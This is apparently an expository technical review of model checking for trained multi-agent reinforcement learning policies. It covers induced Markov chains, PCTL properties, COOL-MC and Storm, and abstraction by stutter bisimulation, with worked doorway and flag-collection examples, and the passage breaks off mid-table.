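# Checking trained multi-agent reinforcement learning policies with abstract models

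## Trained teams, behavioural properties and the models used to check them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. The agents may steer warehouse robots, drones or characters in a game. In the deep variety, a neural network determines each agent's behaviour. The network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which nobody can read as a list of rules. To find out whether such a team is safe, a developer can run it many times and count the accidents. The alternative is model checking, in which the developer builds a mathematical model of the team in its environment, writes the requirement as a logical formula, and computes whether the model satisfies it. The full model of a realistic team is usually far too large to check, so most of the work goes into finding a smaller model, called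 an abstraction, and working out what a result on it implies for the networks.

### Learning from reward, alone and in a team

A single learning agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards. This sum usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one.

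The standard model for several agents is a Markov game. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021), the game consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent $i$, a discount factor, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s, \vec a)$, which gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agents simultaneously take the joint action $\vec a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The transition function uses the joint action because what happens to one robot in a doorway depends on what the other robot does. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier states or actions. A joint policy is the collection of all the agents' policies. In a fully cooperative game, every agent receives the same reward.

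Agents seldom see the whole state. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the cooperative case, where each agent has a local policy that maps the agent's history of actions and observations to its next action. Agents that react only to their latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than agents that use their history, so many practical policies include memory.

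Agents can be trained with more information than they will have when they act. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use anything available in the simulator, such as the true state or the other agents' policies. One common arrangement has one actor per agent and a central critic, a network that estimates how well the whole team is doing. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to improve the actors. After training, the actors run on local information alone, without the critic. Amato calls centralised training with decentralised execution the most common approach, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still treat it as the typical way to obtain a cooperative team. Verification therefore has to cover the actors acting together on partial views. Whoever checks them can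 still use the full state, because the model is built offline.

A high reward is weak evidence of good behaviour. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train drones to capture three targets on a grid, with a reward of 10 per target, 100 for completing the mission, −1 per collision and −0.01 per time step. Before the time penalty, a run that captures all three targets scores 130 with no collisions and 125 with five. Collisions barely change the reward that training tries to increase, so the safety requirement has to be written down separately.

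### From a game to a Markov chain

A Markov game leaves the choice of action open in every state. Once the policies are fixed, that freedom disappears. If agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, and the agents choose independently given the state, then the team moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_{\vec a} P(s' \mid s, \vec a) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

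If the policies always choose the same action in the same state, the sum has a single term. The result is the induced Markov chain, a purely probabilistic model. It consists of a set of states, an initial state, a table of transition probabilities in which each row sums to 1, and labels such as "collision" on the states where they apply. It doesn't include the rewards, which were used for training, or specify what the agents should do.

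The construction requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action, a condition that Gross and Spieker (2024) set in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, where they verify policies that choose their actions at random. Agents can have a local view as long as the current state determines what each one observes. If a policy has memory, the formula above fails unless the model's state includes that memory. The chain describes one particular set of trained networks, so retraining an agent produces a new chain to check.

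### Writing the requirement in PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a language for requirements on such chains. Its central expression, $P_{\le p}(\psi)$, holds in a state if the runs starting there satisfy $\psi$ with total probability at most $p$; $\ge$, $<$ and $>$ can replace $\le$. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the usual operators for $\psi$, which describes a run over time: $\mathrm{F}\,a$ means that $a$ eventually becomes true, $\mathrm{G}\,a$ that $a$ is always true, $\mathrm{X}\,a$ that $a$ is true in the next state, and $a\,\mathrm{U}\,b$ that $b$ eventually becomes true and $a$ holds until then. A step bound sets a deadline, so $\mathrm{F}^{\le 200}\,a$ means that $a$ becomes true within 200 steps.

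A safety property for drones, from Farooq and Iqbal, is

$$P_{\le 0.01}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{collision}),$$

a collision occurs with probability at most 1%. El Mqirmi and colleagues have a team that must collect flags and get past cameras, and one of their goal-reaching properties is $P_{\ge 0.8}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{goal}_{\textit{all}})$: with probability at least 0.8, all agents reach the goal area. For cooperation, Farooq and Iqbal include a requirement on how evenly the drones share the work,

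$$P_{\ge 0.8}(\mathrm{G}\ |\textit{effort}_i - \textit{effort}_j| \le \varepsilon),$$

where a drone's effort is the fraction of time steps in which it moves. With probability at least 0.8, the difference between two drones stays within a margin $\varepsilon$ for the whole run.

Drones that start in separate cells and never move satisfy both the collision property and the workload property. Only the goal-reaching property rules them out, so a list containing just safety properties is a poor specification.

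### Two robots and a doorway

In an invented example, two robots try to pass through the same doorway in opposite directions. With their policies fixed, the induced chain has four states.

| From | to approach | to meet | to passed | to collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approach | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| meet | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

From "approach", the robots go through the door one after the other with probability 0.9, or meet at it with probability 0.1. From "meet", they back off and start again with probability 0.8, or collide with probability 0.2. The run ends at "passed" or "collided". The model must satisfy $P_{\le 0.03}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{collided})$ at "approach".

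Let $x$ be the probability of an eventual collision from "approach" and $y$ the same probability from "meet". From "approach" a collision is possible only by way of "meet", so $x = 0.1y$. From "meet" there is an immediate collision with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.8 the robots are back where they started, with collision probability $x$ again. Hence $y = 0.2 + 0.8x$, and substituting gives

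$$x = 0.1(0.2 + 0.8x) = 0.02 + 0.08x.$$

So $0.92x = 0.02$ and $x \approx 0.0217$, or about 0.022. That is below 0.03, and the property holds.

The loop back to "approach" accounts for the difference between 0.0217 and 0.02. A collision on the first attempt has probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$; the second attempt adds 0.0016, the third about 0.0001, and so on. The difference is small, but with a limit of 0.02, a calculation that stopped after the first attempt would give a pass when the correct result is a fail.

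A threshold also means little unless the property specifies where a run starts and ends. From "meet", the collision probability is $y \approx 0.217$, ten times the earlier figure of 0.0217. That earlier figure is for one crossing. If the robots must cross twice, and the crossings are independent, the probability of a collision rises to about 0.043, which is over the limit.

A model checker is a program that does this for chains with thousands or millions of states. For a property like the one above, it sets up one linear equation per state and solves the system, in practice mostly by iterative numerical methods, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain. PRISM and Storm are the two tools that recur in this field, and PRISM is also the name of a widely used language for describing the models. Simulation can only estimate the probability. With a true rate of 0.0217, a thousand simulated crossings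 would typically give an estimate with a 95% margin of about ±0.009, which is too wide to tell whether the rate is below 0.03. The model checker's result has no sampling error, but it is correct only if the numbers in the table are right.

### One decision or a whole run

The doorway property is about trajectories, but much of the verification software for neural networks checks narrower properties. Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise and multi-step verification, and illustrate both with a robot that has a range sensor and can go forward, left or right.

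Step-wise verification checks a single evaluation of the network. The user specifies a set of inputs $\mathcal X$, for instance all sensor readings within a small margin of "obstacle directly ahead", and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal Y$, here the ones for which "forward" scores highest. The tool then either finds an input in $\mathcal X$ that leads to a forbidden output or proves that none exists. The tool needs no model of the environment. Step-wise verification is the most mature part of the field, but solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

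Multi-step verification analyses the policy and the environment together. In the survey's version of the example, the robot can start anywhere in a set $\mathcal X_0$, and no trajectory from that set may ever reach a collision state. This requirement is a stricter, non-probabilistic version of $P_{\le p}(\mathrm{F}\ \textit{collision})$. Verifying it requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and the computation required grows quickly with the horizon. The survey found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step tools.

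Single-step and multi-step checks can disagree. A policy can be robust at each separate time step and still end in an accident, because small errors accumulate over a long run. In a team, an accident can also come from the combination of the agents' decisions. At the doorway, "go forward" may be a good decision for either robot if the other waits, but the robots collide if both go forward. One open question listed by Marzari and colleagues is when checking agents one at a time is enough to guarantee the safety of the team. Checks of PCTL properties on an induced chain are multi-step, so they can capture how the agents' decisions combine, but they need a model that includes every agent at once.

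### Why the model has to shrink

The number of joint states grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents on a 20 by 20 grid can each stand in 400 cells, which gives $400^5$, or about $10^{13}$, joint positions. Storing one byte per position would take about ten terabytes, and including velocities, messages or the targets still to be captured would increase the total. In the flag-collecting task of El Mqirmi and colleagues, going from one agent to three increases the number of states from about 15,000 to about 820 million.

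Part of the growth comes from leaving the agents' choices open. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, Gross (2025) tried to check the closing phase of a two-player Pokémon battle without first fixing the policies, and the check ran out of memory on a model with 31.5 million states. Fixing the policies makes the model smaller, because the chain then needs only the states the trained team can reach. It can still be too large if the team can reach an enormous number of states or if positions are continuous. Sometimes only a simulator is available, with no table of transition probabilities.

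Researchers have responded with several sorts of abstraction, and a "pass" has a different meaning for each.

A conservative abstraction covers everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Suppose the doorway robots meet with probability 0.1 when the corridor is crowded and 0.05 when it is empty. A model that ignores crowding merges the two situations and uses the worse probability, 0.1, throughout. It gives 0.0217 again, so the pass against a limit of 0.03 holds for both corridors. The same model fails against a limit of 0.02, but this result is ambiguous because the true figure for an always-empty corridor is only about 0.010. El Mqirmi and colleagues apply the same idea when they check safety using each camera's highest detection probability, whichever route the agent takes past it. A pass on a safety property therefore transfers to the system as modelled, while a fail may be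 an artefact of the merging. The pass does not cover conditions missing from the model, such as a wet floor that makes the robots slide.

A sampled model takes its states and probabilities from recorded runs. If the 0.1 in the doorway table came from 20 meetings in 200 approaches, the verdict that the collision probability is below 0.03 holds as long as the true meeting probability is at most about 0.134. But 20 in 200 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true meeting probability of nearly 0.15, which would give a collision probability of about 0.034. The pass therefore applies to the estimated chain, and extending it to the robots requires a statistical argument. A rare transition that never occurred in the recordings gets probability zero unless the modeller assigns it another value, and 300 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of 1%.

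The remaining approach simplifies the policies. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests on quantities such as the distance to the nearest neighbour, can imitate a neural network closely and is much easier to translate into a model checker's language. The imitation is usually measured by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the tree and the network pick the same action. A passed check applies only to the tree. With a fidelity of 98% and runs of 200 steps, an agent's network would depart from its tree about four times per run on average, and fidelity does not measure whether those departures happen in open space or next to another drone. Farooq and Iqbal, who use such trees, state that they verify an abstraction and claim no provably conservative bounds. They then run the original networks in simulation to see whether the numbers agree. Their pipeline also estimates the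 behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded runs, so a pass in their study is subject to the limitations of both simplified policies and sampled models.

All of these are post-hoc checks, which assess the finished policies without changing them, typically before deployment. A shield, as El Mqirmi and colleagues describe it, changes what the team does while it trains or runs by inspecting each proposed action and blocking or replacing the unsafe ones.

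## Following the trained policies state by state: turn-based games

The most direct way to check a team is to leave its networks unchanged and build only the part of the induced Markov chain that the team can reach. Gross did this for games in which agents take turns. Gross first presented the study at a conference in Lisbon in February 2023, and the January 2025 version has the same figures. The study builds on *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a program of the same name that trains a single policy and checks it with Storm.

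### Building the chain one state at a time

COOL-MC needs a description of the environment in the PRISM language. The description lists the variables that make up a state, followed by a set of commands. Each command gives an action, the condition under which it is available, and the probabilities of its outcomes. For example, in square 3, "right" might lead to square 4 with probability 0.9 and have no effect with probability 0.1. A few pages of commands can define billions of transitions. COOL-MC can work out the successors of any state from the commands without first writing out the whole model.

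To fit a team into this single-policy program, Gross adds a variable called "turn" to the state and puts a small piece of code around the networks. This code reads the variable and passes the state to the network of the agent whose turn it is, so the rest of the program can treat the team as a single policy. The construction then runs as follows:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Read "turn", run that agent's network on the state, and take the action it selects.
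3. Find this action in the PRISM model and add every state it can lead to, with its probability. Ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, together with the PCTL property.

In a turn-based version of the doorway example, robot A moves first, and its network selects "go". The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and A stalls in the doorway with probability 0.1. The program adds both outcomes to the chain as states where it is B's turn. If B's network selects "go" when the door is clear and "wait" when A is stuck in it, the program then adds the outcomes of those two moves. It does not add the states that would follow if A waited at the start or if B drove into A.

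The omitted parts of the game have probability zero under these policies, so leaving them out doesn't change the probabilities that Storm computes from the initial state. The size and architecture of the networks don't matter, because the construction uses only the action that each network selects.

Building the chain takes most of the time. For one chain with a million states, Gross and colleagues report that building took 3,106 seconds and checking took 226. Construction can stop wherever the property is already decided, which is presumably why chains built to check two properties of the same game can differ slightly in size.

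A deadline is a number of steps, and each turn is one step. An agent that is out of the game still gets its turn, with an action that only passes the turn on. In a three-agent game, a deadline of 200 steps therefore covers about 67 rounds, however many agents are still playing.

### Results from four games

Gross trained agents for a Pokémon battle, noughts and crosses, a coin-collecting game and a gambling game known as a multi-armed bandit.

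| Game | Event | Probability | States | Transitions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 5 hit points | a given player wins | 0.34 | 213 | 640 | 14 |
| Pokémon, 20 hit points | a given player uses its healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 40,315 | 401 |
| Pokémon, full battle | a given player wins | none within 24 hours | – | – | – |
| Noughts and crosses | a player fills a row in a given order | 1.0 | 18 | 30 | 0.5 |
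| Coin collection, 3 agents | two agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 275 | 47 |
| Bandit, 25 agents | a given agent loses | 0.0 | 50 | 51 | 5 |
| Bandit, 100 agents | a given agent loses | 0.0 | 100 | 100 | 296 |

In the Pokémon model, each player has one creature, which can attack, poison the opponent, put it to sleep or heal itself. Attacks can fail, and the damage varies at random. With 5 hit points left on each side and no potions, one player wins with probability 0.34 and the other with 0.66. These probabilities add up to 1, so the battle ends. Another query on this endgame gave probability 0 that a player ever uses its poison attack, which the win rate doesn't show.

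With 20 hit points and one potion, the chain has 6,720 states, compared with 31.5 million when the players' choices are left open. But the construction for a full battle, which starts with 100 hit points and three potions, hadn't finished after 24 hours. Both endgames took 0.06 to 0.07 seconds per state. At that speed, 24 hours is enough for about 1.4 million states, so the trained players can probably reach more than that in a full battle.

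The coin-collecting game has the clearest safety result. Three agents move around a 4 by 4 grid, and the game ends if two of them collide, which happens with probability 0.36. The reward was 100 for a coin and 1 for any other round, with no penalty for a collision beyond the lost future rewards. Gross wasn't trying to train particularly good agents, so the figure doesn't show what this kind of training can achieve. But a developer couldn't learn the collision probability from the agents' average rewards of about 30, 112 and 118.

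### A hundred agents, a hundred states

In the bandit game, each agent in turn picks one of two slot-machine arms and earns a point as long as it is alive. Gross could check the whole game with at most 23 agents, which gave about 100 million states. A count this large is expected if each agent is either alive or dead, because 23 agents then have $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, combinations, and tracking whose turn it is multiplies that number. With the policies fixed, Gross could check games with more than 100 agents.

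The chains behind this result are tiny. For 25 agents, the chain has 50 states and 51 transitions. Every state needs at least one outgoing transition, so one state has two successors and the other 49 have one each. For 100 agents, the chain has 100 states and 100 transitions, so every state has exactly one successor and the game can unfold in only one way. Simulating it once, until a state repeated, would have given the same answer as the model checker.

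So fixing the policies left very little to explore in this game, but large teams aren't always easy to check. If each of the 100 agents had a small chance of losing a hit point on its turn, the chain could contain $2^{100}$ states after a single round, even with the same networks making the same choices.

Even in the bandit game, the time per state rises with team size, from about 0.1 seconds with 25 agents to about 3 seconds with 100. At 3 seconds per state, a chain as large as the one for the 20-hit-point Pokémon endgame would take five and a half hours. Gross describes the growth as exponential, but an exponential curve through these two values would reach about 9 seconds at 125 agents, and the published chart only goes up to about 6. A steep power law in team size may fit better.

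An experiment from the 2022 work on COOL-MC shows that fixing a policy can leave the number of states almost unchanged. A single agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 by 10 grid. The whole model has 1,077,628 states, and the chain for the trained policy has 1,000,000, or $100^3$, which covers every combination of positions for the agent and the two obstacles. The reduction is small because the obstacles move around whatever the agent does. Fixing the policy did cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which was enough to make the check feasible. On a 12 by 12 grid, the chain grew to nearly 3 million states and the check failed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The number of agents is a poor predictor of difficulty here, because how much the environment varies by itself matters more.

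*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) applies the same construction to cooperative teams whose agents act simultaneously, each on its own partial observation. One team ran four machines in a factory. The full model had 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The chain for the trained team had 11,629 states. The computation took 2 hours and 20 minutes and gave a probability of 0.58 that the team finishes all its jobs.

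In another of their games, this method could handle at most 18 agents. The program has to call the team's code for every joint action in every state. With two actions per agent, that is $2^{18}$, or 262,144, calls per state. At 19 agents, the PRISM model became too large to read in. A turn-based game avoids this growth because only one agent's actions are available in any state. Handling more than 100 agents therefore depends on the game being turn-based and having almost no randomness.

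### What the PRISM model has to contain

Storm's results are only as accurate as the PRISM model, and somebody has to write every rule and probability of the game into that model. Gross's Pokémon model simplifies the competition it is based on by giving each player one creature and letting both players see the full state. COOL-MC also lets users train a policy in a separate simulator and check it against a PRISM model, without requiring any formal relation between the simulator and the model. Users can avoid a mismatch between them by training inside the PRISM model, which COOL-MC also supports, but the model can still differ from reality.

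The turn-based study assumes that each agent sees the full current state. Gross calls an extension to partial views straightforward. The factory team supports this claim, since the modeller supplies a function that computes each agent's observation from the state. States and actions must be discrete, and the policies can't have memory.

The chain also has a single initial state, so the collision probability of 0.36 applies to only one starting layout of the grid. Any other layout needs its own check, unless the model's first step picks a layout at random.

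### Replacing a random policy by its most likely action

In the turn-based study, when a policy chooses its actions at random, COOL-MC always takes the most likely action instead. This probably makes no difference for Gross's agents, because their training settings are those of deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. Such agents normally take the highest-valued action after training. If a policy still chooses at random after training, the replacement can reverse the result of the check.

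Suppose that robot A is standing in the doorway and that B's policy is to wait with probability 0.9 and go with probability 0.1. If B goes, the robots collide. If B waits, A clears the doorway with probability 0.5 and B can pass safely; otherwise B faces the same situation again. The probability $x$ of an eventual collision satisfies

$$x = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times x,$$

so $x = 0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$. With the most likely action, B always waits, A eventually leaves, and the collision probability is 0. The check reports a pass for a limit of 0.03, when the true figure is six times that limit.

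The simplified policy can also fail a requirement that the real one meets. If B waits with probability 0.9 even when the door is free, the simplified robot never moves, so it fails any requirement to get through. The real robot eventually gets through with probability 1. A result for the simplified policy, whether a pass or a fail, therefore may not hold for the real one.

Gross and Spieker found an equally extreme case in *Crazy Climber*, a single-player game about climbing a wall while avoiding falling objects. The collision probability was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it ran as trained. The query has no deadline, so a plausible explanation is that a small risk at each step adds up to certainty over an endless run. In their other three queries, on two more games, always taking the most likely action did not change the reported probabilities.

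Their remedy is to follow every action the policy might take and weight it by its probability, as in the formula for the induced chain. This gives the correct figure but loses most of the saving. In *Crazy Climber*, the number of states rose from 8,192 to 40,960. In an obstacle-avoidance game, it rose from 625 to 15,625, and the time rose from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. In all three games, the chain for the random policy had exactly as many states as the whole environment. Networks of the type they trained usually give every action a positive probability, in which case the policy can reach every state that is reachable in the game. With 23 bandit agents of this kind, the chain would have about 100 million states, as many as the whole game. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from policies that always choose the same action in the same state.

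### COOL-MC in 2026

Work on COOL-MC has continued in 2026, mostly on single policies. In February, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied it to a model of intensive care derived from about 17,000 patient records. By then, the program could also train a policy with a shield and estimate which inputs drive its decisions. The sepsis policy achieved the best possible survival probability in the model, but relied mainly on earlier doses and much less on the patient's current condition. A study of blood-platelet stocks, *COOL-MC* (2026), takes the same approach to one trained policy.

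*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) comes closest to a team setting. It checks a policy that decides each year what to do about three bridges with a shared budget. A single network sees the full state and picks the action for all three bridges, so there is only one agent, though its actions have three parts. The chain used to compute the probability of a bridge failure has 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full model. Under this policy, the probability that a bridge fails within 20 years is 0.035, while the best possible policy would reduce it to 0. The model draws the bridges' initial condition at random in its first step, so one chain covers many starting situations.

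In the bridge study, if the network selects an unavailable action, such as a repair that exceeds the budget, the program substitutes the first available action in a fixed order. The computed probability is therefore for the network combined with this rule, and it applies to a deployed system only if that system uses the same rule.

In November, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used language models to write the weights of small networks directly, without training, and COOL-MC to check the results. The largest model had 16,496 states, and each network was again a single agent. One network had to complete two taxi jobs without ever carrying a passenger on a nearly empty tank. A repair step raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1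 to 0. In another test, six networks completed two taxi jobs with probability 1, but two of them completed three jobs with probability 0. Those two made their mistakes in states after the second job, which the two-job check does not reach.

Storm now also supports models with uncertain probabilities and partial observation, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. However, none of the 2026 case studies with COOL-MC checks several agents. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) still describe COOL-MC as a tool for single- and multi-agent policies, but they chose testing over model checking for their new work on teams.

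## Checking an abstract plan before learning: the guarded flag-collection task

COOL-MC starts from trained networks and explores the states their actions reach. El Mqirmi and colleagues, who presented their method in May 2021, work in the opposite order. They first write a coarse plan for the team, such as "agent 2 goes to room C and then to room E", use Storm to check it against the requirements, and then train networks to carry it out. No trained policy exists when the model checker runs, so this is not a pure post-hoc check. Its results apply to the networks only if the plan's probabilities hold in the detailed game and the networks follow the plan.

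### Three agents, six flags and four cameras

The agents move cell by cell through a building of rooms and halls, pick up as many of six flags as they can, and head for a goal area. Cameras watch four doorways, which an agent can cross in full view, in partial view or along a hidden edge. Using the hidden edge instead of crossing in full view cuts the detection probability from 0.21 to 0.07 at the riskiest doorway, from 0.18 to 0.06 at another, and from 0.15 to 0.05 at the remaining two. A detected agent is out of the game. An episode ends when every agent is out or at the goal, or when it reaches the step limit (1,000 in the experiments).

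The requirements treat agent 1 as the most valuable robot. The probability that the cameras catch it must be below 0.15, while the limit for agents 2 and 3 is 0.3. The requirements also set minimum probabilities of reaching the goal, and the expected team reward must be at least 7. The team earns 1 for each flag and 1 for each agent that reaches the goal, so a perfect run scores 9.

### Plans made of options

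El Mqirmi and colleagues shrink the game from its 820 million states by replacing single moves with options. An option is a triple $o = \langle I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o \rangle$, where $I_o$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi_o$ is the policy the agent follows during the option, and $\beta_o$ is the set of states in which the option stops. For example, the option "go from hall B to room C" can start in any cell of hall B and stops once the agent is in room C.

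Options take different amounts of time. In this method, agents that finish early wait until everyone is done, and then the team picks its next joint option. Waiting slows the team down, but it gives the abstract game a clear sequence of decision points.

An abstract Markov game has the same components as an ordinary one, with options in place of actions and abstract states in place of detailed ones. A function $z$ maps each detailed state to its abstract state, which might record the room each agent is in and the flags already taken, but not the exact cells. The transition probabilities are

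$$\bar P(\bar s' \mid \bar s, \vec o) = \sum_{s:\, z(s) = \bar s} w_s \sum_{s':\, z(s') = \bar s'} P(s' \mid s, \vec o).$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, \vec o)$ is the probability that the joint option $\vec o$, started in $s$, ends in $s'$. The inner sum adds these probabilities over all the detailed end states that belong to $\bar s'$. The outer sum averages the result over the detailed states in which the option could have started, with weights $w_s$.

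An average can be wrong for every starting cell. If half the cells lead to a full-view crossing with a detection probability of 0.18 and half to a hidden crossing with a probability of 0.06, the formula gives 0.12. Averaging is harmless when the option leads to the same place from every merged state, and stutter bisimulation is one way to ensure this.

### Merging states that differ only in invisible steps

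Walking across a hall changes an agent's cell but none of the labels that a property can mention. Such moves are called stutter steps. A stutter bisimulation sorts the states into groups that meet two conditions:

- All states in a group have the same labels.
- Whatever one state in a group can do in a single action, every other state in the group can reproduce with an option. The option must lead to each group with the same probability. On the way, it may pass only through states of the starting group and then of the group where it ends.

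The last part is the branching condition. It rules out options that reach the right room by way of somewhere else.

Partition refinement finds the groups. It begins by putting all states with the same labels together, then looks for an action that only some members of a group can reproduce, and separates those members from the rest. It stops when no such action is left.

In an invented example, a robot walks back and forth in a hall with three cells in a row, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. From $h_3$ it can cross a watched doorway, which takes it to the room $r$ with probability 0.9 and to the state "caught", $c$, with probability 0.1. From $h_2$ it can fall into a pit, $h_4$, which is also labelled "hall" but has no way out.

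| Round | Groups | Action that forces a split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $\{h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4\}, \{r\}, \{c\}$ | the crossing from $h_3$, which $h_4$ can't reproduce |
| After one split | $\{h_1, h_2, h_3\}, \{h_4\}, \{r\}, \{c\}$ | none |

The crossing doesn't separate $h_1$ from $h_3$, because a robot in $h_1$ can walk to $h_3$ without leaving the group and then cross with the same probabilities. A robot in the pit can't do this, so the pit gets its own group. Falling into the pit then counts as a visible change, so the algorithm checks the remaining hall cells again. All three stay together, because the robot can walk to $h_2$ from any of them and fall. If the robot couldn't return from $h_3$ to $h_2$, another round would split off $h_3$.

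*An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (2016) gives a procedure of this kind for systems without probabilities. It runs in $O(m \log n)$ time, where $m$ is the number of transitions and $n$ is the number of states. The procedure is correct because no split separates equivalent states, and when no further splits are needed, states in the same group are all equivalent. El Mqirmi and colleagues adapt a slower textbook version to probabilities and joint options.

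### What carries over to the detailed game

El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that two stutter-bisimilar Markov games satisfy exactly the same formulas of weak PCTL, which is PCTL without "next" and without time-bounded "until". Both passes and fails therefore transfer from one game to the other, whereas with a conservative abstraction a fail may not.

For a policy in one game, the proof constructs a policy in the other whose runs visit the same groups in the same order with the same probabilities, though they may stay in each group for a different number of steps. The truth value of an unbounded "until" depends only on the order in which a run visits the groups, so these differences in timing do not affect it.

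The excluded operators count steps. In the example, a robot in $h_1$ is three moves from the room, while the abstract robot gets there in one. "The robot is in the room in the next state" and "the robot reaches the room within two steps" can therefore have different truth values in the two games, so a check of the abstract plan can't verify that a deadline is met. Even "eventually reaches the goal" changes its meaning slightly in the experiment, because test episodes stop after 1,000 steps. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (2011) also drops the next-state and step-bounded operators in its study of weak bisimulations, a closely related family.

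For a particular plan, the proof shows that some detailed policy has the plan's probabilities, but it does not show that the trained networks are such a policy.

The branching condition is awkward for a team. Suppose the plan sends agent 1 into room A and agent 2 into room B. Both labels change at once in the abstract game, so in the building the agents would have to wait at their doors and step through together. Each agent has an idle action, so this is possible, but a shield that enforced it would constantly interrupt training. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore define a relaxed bisimulation for the shield only. Each agent's own labels, such as its room, must still change all at once, but they can change at a different time from the other agents' labels. Shared labels, such as the flags already taken, form a separate set.

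According to their second theorem, the relaxed version preserves:

- every weak PCTL formula that mentions only one agent's own labels;
- formulas about any agents whose only temporal operator is "eventually";
- formulas that contain a single label, including those with "until".

It does not cover formulas that depend on the order of events across agents, such as "agent 1 stays out of room A until agent 2 reaches the goal".

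The claim about "eventually" looks too broad as stated. Suppose the plan makes two robots swap rooms A and B. In the abstract game, they change places in one joint step and never share a room. In the building, robot 1 may enter room B before robot 2 has left. Each robot's label still changes only once, so the relaxed condition holds, but "eventually both robots are in room B" has probability 0 under the plan and can have probability 1 in the building. The published proof compares the runs only at the points where matching segments begin, and the robots share room B between those points.

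A modeller can avoid the problem by making "both in the same room" a shared label, because the relaxed condition then forbids the overlap. The problem doesn't affect the requirements in the flag task anyway. An agent that is out of the game or at the goal stays that way, so the order in which agents reach those states doesn't matter.

### One model with the highest detection probabilities, one with the lowest

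Agents trained with deep reinforcement learning may never learn to use the hidden edge of a doorway. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore build two abstract games with the same states and options. They check the limits on capture in a game where every crossing has the full-view detection probability, so a pass is meant to hold however badly the agents cross. They check the goal and reward requirements in a game where every crossing has the hidden-edge probability, so a pass on a goal requirement means only that a well-trained team could meet it.

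Neither model is strictly stutter-bisimilar to the full game. An agent in a hall can cross a watched doorway in three ways, so an exact abstraction would have three options for each of these doorways. A model with only the full-view crossing can't reproduce a crossing with a detection probability of 0.06. The preservation theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to the probabilities that Storm computes, which are better understood as a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate.

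The highest probabilities give the worst case for a single agent on a fixed route, but they may not for a team. Suppose agent 3 crosses a doorway only if agent 2 has already got through another, and the full-view probability is 0.15 at both. The pessimistic model gives agent 3 a capture probability of $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. If agent 2 uses the hidden edge and agent 3 crosses in full view, that probability is $0.95 \times 0.15 = 0.1425$. With a limit of 0.13, the plan would pass the check, but the team could still exceed it. To cover every combination, the model would have to let each detection probability vary within its range.

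### One plan in a thousand

El Mqirmi and colleagues generated 1,000 abstract joint policies, and Storm found one that met all the requirements. They then trained the three agents on this plan with deep Q-learning, each agent learning independently. They did five training runs of 20,000 episodes each and evaluated every final policy over 10,000 runs.

During training, a shield blocked any proposed action that would break the plan. The agent then stayed where it was and received a reward of −1. The agent received an extra reward of 1 for completing an option.

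The table gives the plan's probabilities in the abstract models and the averages for the trained teams. In the "no shield" experiment, the agents learned the same plan, but departing from it ended the episode with a reward of −1. "Plain" means ordinary training without a plan.

| Event | Requirement | Plan | With shield | No shield | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras catch all agents | < 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
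| Cameras catch agent 1 | < 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Cameras catch agent 2 | < 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.002 |
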